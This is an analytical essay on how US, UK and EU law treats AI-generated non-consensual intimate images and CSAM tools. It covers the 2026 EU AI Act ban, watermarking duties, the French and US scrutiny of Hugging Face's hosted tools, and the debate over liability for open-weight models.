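The US Take It Down Act regulates pictures rather than the models that make them. Since May 2025 it has been a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of a real person without consent, or to threaten to do so. The act covers AI pictures that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that carry users' posts have had to remove such a picture within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

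A developer does not break this law by publishing weights, and an add-on that can generate nude images of a real woman is not an intimate picture. The act also does not punish someone who makes a picture but does not share it. It applies only once there is a victim, and its removal provisions help only once that victim has found the picture.

The United Kingdom has gone further and made some tools themselves illegal. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. This would help police act against the trade in fine-tuned models on the dark web, because if they found such a model on someone's computer, they would not have to find any pictures. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion should fall outside the offence, because nobody made or adapted it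 for that purpose.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one. In December 2025 the government announced that it would also ban tools designed to undress people in pictures.

Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) report in *Targeted and Ignored* that Britain now also has a 48-hour deadline for removals, whereas the European Union sets no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50, including 46 women, depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it. The 50 include eight members whose manipulated pictures were online at the time and 22 who appeared on pages that showed their portrait or biography next to a link to an undressing app. Many of these sites are small and based offshore, so a deadline would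 help only if someone could enforce it.

### The European ban

The European Union has gone furthest in regulating the systems themselves. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended its 2024 AI Act to ban AI systems that make CSAM or intimate material without consent. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and the ban has applied since 2 December. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it applies to anyone who places a system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

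Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new articles. They prohibit a provider from offering a system in either of two cases:

1. The provider intends the system to make such material.
2. Making it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A website built on Stable Diffusion and advertised for undressing people clearly falls under the first case, and its operator is the provider. A general photo editor that undresses a woman when simply asked to, as most of the Hugging Face tools in AI Forensics' test did, looks like the second case. A base model that can depict a user's neighbour only after someone trains an add-on is less likely to qualify, because the training may count as a significant modification.

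Stable Diffusion's output filter is a harder example, because switching it off hardly seems like a significant modification. The regulation's introduction says safeguards should withstand foreseeable workarounds that don't require one. It lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, training a model to refuse, output filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Only the first two change the model's weights, and further training can undo both.

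The introduction makes some allowance for open models. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the system, and what is reasonable depends partly on how the provider released it. A company with a website can be expected to follow reports of misuse and block accounts. The developer of an open model cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, so it presumably does not have to, but it might have to fix the next version.

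It is also unclear whether weights alone count as an AI system. The original act treats a model as a component that needs something more, such as a user interface, to become a system. *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa* (Alexandersson, 2026), a commentary for a Swedish digital-rights group, notes that the act's exemption for open-source systems does not extend to banned practices. Alexandersson doubts that the ban covers distributing weights in the same way as offering a finished tool, but states without qualification that it is illegal to share an add-on made for undressing people. That is plausible for a file with only one purpose, but it depends on whether the ban covers distributing weights, which the commentary leaves open.

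It is also unclear whether the ban covers private users. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the forbidden material, even if the system itself is legal. Alexandersson thinks this includes anyone who makes such pictures on a home computer, but the act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law will therefore probably matter more for them, as Alexandersson also expects. A separate EU directive from 2024 requires member states to criminalise producing sexual deepfakes and then making them available to the public, so it does not require states to punish someone who keeps the picture private.

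For adults, the ban covers only realistic pictures of exposed intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. Many of the pictures Grok made in January 2026 showed women in bikinis and would be legal under this rule. The American act has a similar limit. Neither law covers everything that angered the public about Grok, but a broader ban would have raised harder questions about advertising, satire and art.

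Alexandersson objects that a tool can hardly verify whether someone has consented. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring systems designed to make nude pictures of real people to have a way to collect and prove consent. A general-purpose generator has no way to do this, so its operator will probably refuse all requests for nude pictures of real people, including requests from people who want pictures of themselves. Alexandersson calls this overblocking and thinks the size of the fines will encourage it.

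The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky points out that for small companies and start-ups, the lower of the two applies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million could therefore be fined at most €700,000. National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court.

### Marking AI pictures

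A second EU rule, which came fully into effect on the same day, requires providers to mark AI-generated pictures in a form that software can detect. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay this duty until 2 December, and Jarovsky explains that the later date applies to systems on the market before 2 August. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of turnover. The exemption for open-source systems does not apply here either.

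Providers only have to make the marks as robust as is technically feasible, and this limit matters for open models. Stable Diffusion's original code added an invisible watermark to each picture, but a user could delete the line that did so. A watermark that the weights produce would be harder to remove, though fine-tuning might weaken it.

| Rule | Developer | Site that hosts models or tools | Platform that shows pictures | User |
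|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Take It Down Act | No duty when releasing a model | May have to remove pictures, but not models | Must remove a reported picture within 48 hours | Must not publish an intimate picture without consent, or threaten to |
| UK offence on tools for making CSAM | Must not make or adapt a tool for this purpose | Must not supply one | Separate laws cover the pictures | Must not possess one |
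| EU ban on AI systems | Bound if it provides a system; unclear for weights alone | Bound if it counts as a provider; otherwise has duties over illegal content | Has duties over illegal content | Bound if acting professionally; otherwise mainly national law |
| EU marking rule | Bound if it provides a system | Bound if it counts as a provider | Not bound by this rule | Not bound by this rule |

### The French referral of Hugging Face

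At the end of July 2026, before the ban applied, France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred Hugging Face to three authorities. She did so after AI Forensics published its test of the site's editing tools. The authorities were the European Commission, Pharos and Arcom (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*). Pharos is the French police service that receives reports of illegal online content. Arcom regulates the media and helps enforce the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets out what online platforms must do about illegal content.

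On 30 July, the Commission said it was examining the findings and pointed to the Digital Services Act and the AI Act (Brandstätter, 2026, *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content*). By early December, no decision from any of the three authorities had been widely reported. When the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information about undressing apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta, but its announcement, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, did not list Hugging Face as a recipient.

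Stan (2026) had warned in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that a ban on apps would miss such tools because they are not apps. The ban's final text covers AI systems of any kind, which seems to include a Space with a prompt box. Regulators may still miss these tools in the ban's first months if they look mainly at app stores.

In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), US Senator Maggie Hassan also asked Hugging Face how many such tools it had found and removed, and gave it until 20 August to answer. The company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some tools, but said it could not technically filter prompts or scan pictures across the whole site. Even if that is true, it does not explain why the company kept hosting popular tools that failed a one-line test. Testing a few hundred of the most-used editing Spaces is a much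 smaller job than scanning every picture.

AI Forensics told Hugging Face about its findings before publication and wanted better moderation. It did not accuse the company of being the source of the tools or of breaking the law.

### Who should answer for a general-purpose model

Hassan also asked Hugging Face to set out what role the host, the person who runs a Space, the developer of the underlying model and any other supplier each play in preventing misuse. With Stable Diffusion these could easily be four different parties, and each can blame the others. The developer can say it made a general tool, the Space's operator that they only put it online, and the host that it only provided the machines. The user may be anonymous.

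One side of the dispute would hold the parties responsible for what they could have foreseen and prevented. A lead researcher at AI Forensics, quoted in Hassan's letter, argued that lacking "the means or will to moderate" should not excuse Hugging Face from responsibility for predictable outcomes. The letter also cites a 2025 article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who argue that companies controlling AI infrastructure are well placed to limit misuse and should act once they learn of it. The Commission took a similar view of providers in 2025. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Issues Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Under EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the Commission expects a provider to respond if it learns, for instance because it runs the platform, that its system has been misused for a banned purpose.

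This argument is strongest for hosts and operators, who can see misuse and stop it. It is weaker for the developer of an open model, who may never hear of an add-on that someone trained at home. But only the developer chooses the training pictures and decides whether to publish the weights. The misuse was also foreseeable by 2022, because Rombach and colleagues had already warned of it.

Others, including Ryan Khurana in 2022, have argued for punishing the person who makes the picture. Alexandersson raises a related concern that the EU now regulates what technology can create as well as what people may publish. Governments could later use the same controls against other kinds of content. If developers were liable for everything strangers did with their weights, few would publish them, and the hospitals, researchers and small firms that use open models lawfully would lose them too.

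The EU's regulation expressly leaves providers free to develop a system's technical capabilities. It holds them responsible for misuse only if they intended it, or if it was foreseeable and they did too little to prevent it. How much this requires of open-weight developers will depend heavily on the Commission's guidelines, which are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more rules or should first enforce the ones it has. Grok is an easier case than an openly released model because a known company runs it and its pictures are posted in public. Shultz and colleagues think new duties are needed as well. They want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and the sites that direct visitors to undressing apps. They also want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to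 check whom they serve.

Alexandersson expects some users to turn to less restricted models from anonymous developers abroad. The ban can do little about these developers directly, but anyone who wants to reach a large audience still needs a search engine, a host or a way to take payments, and the companies that provide these are much easier to find.
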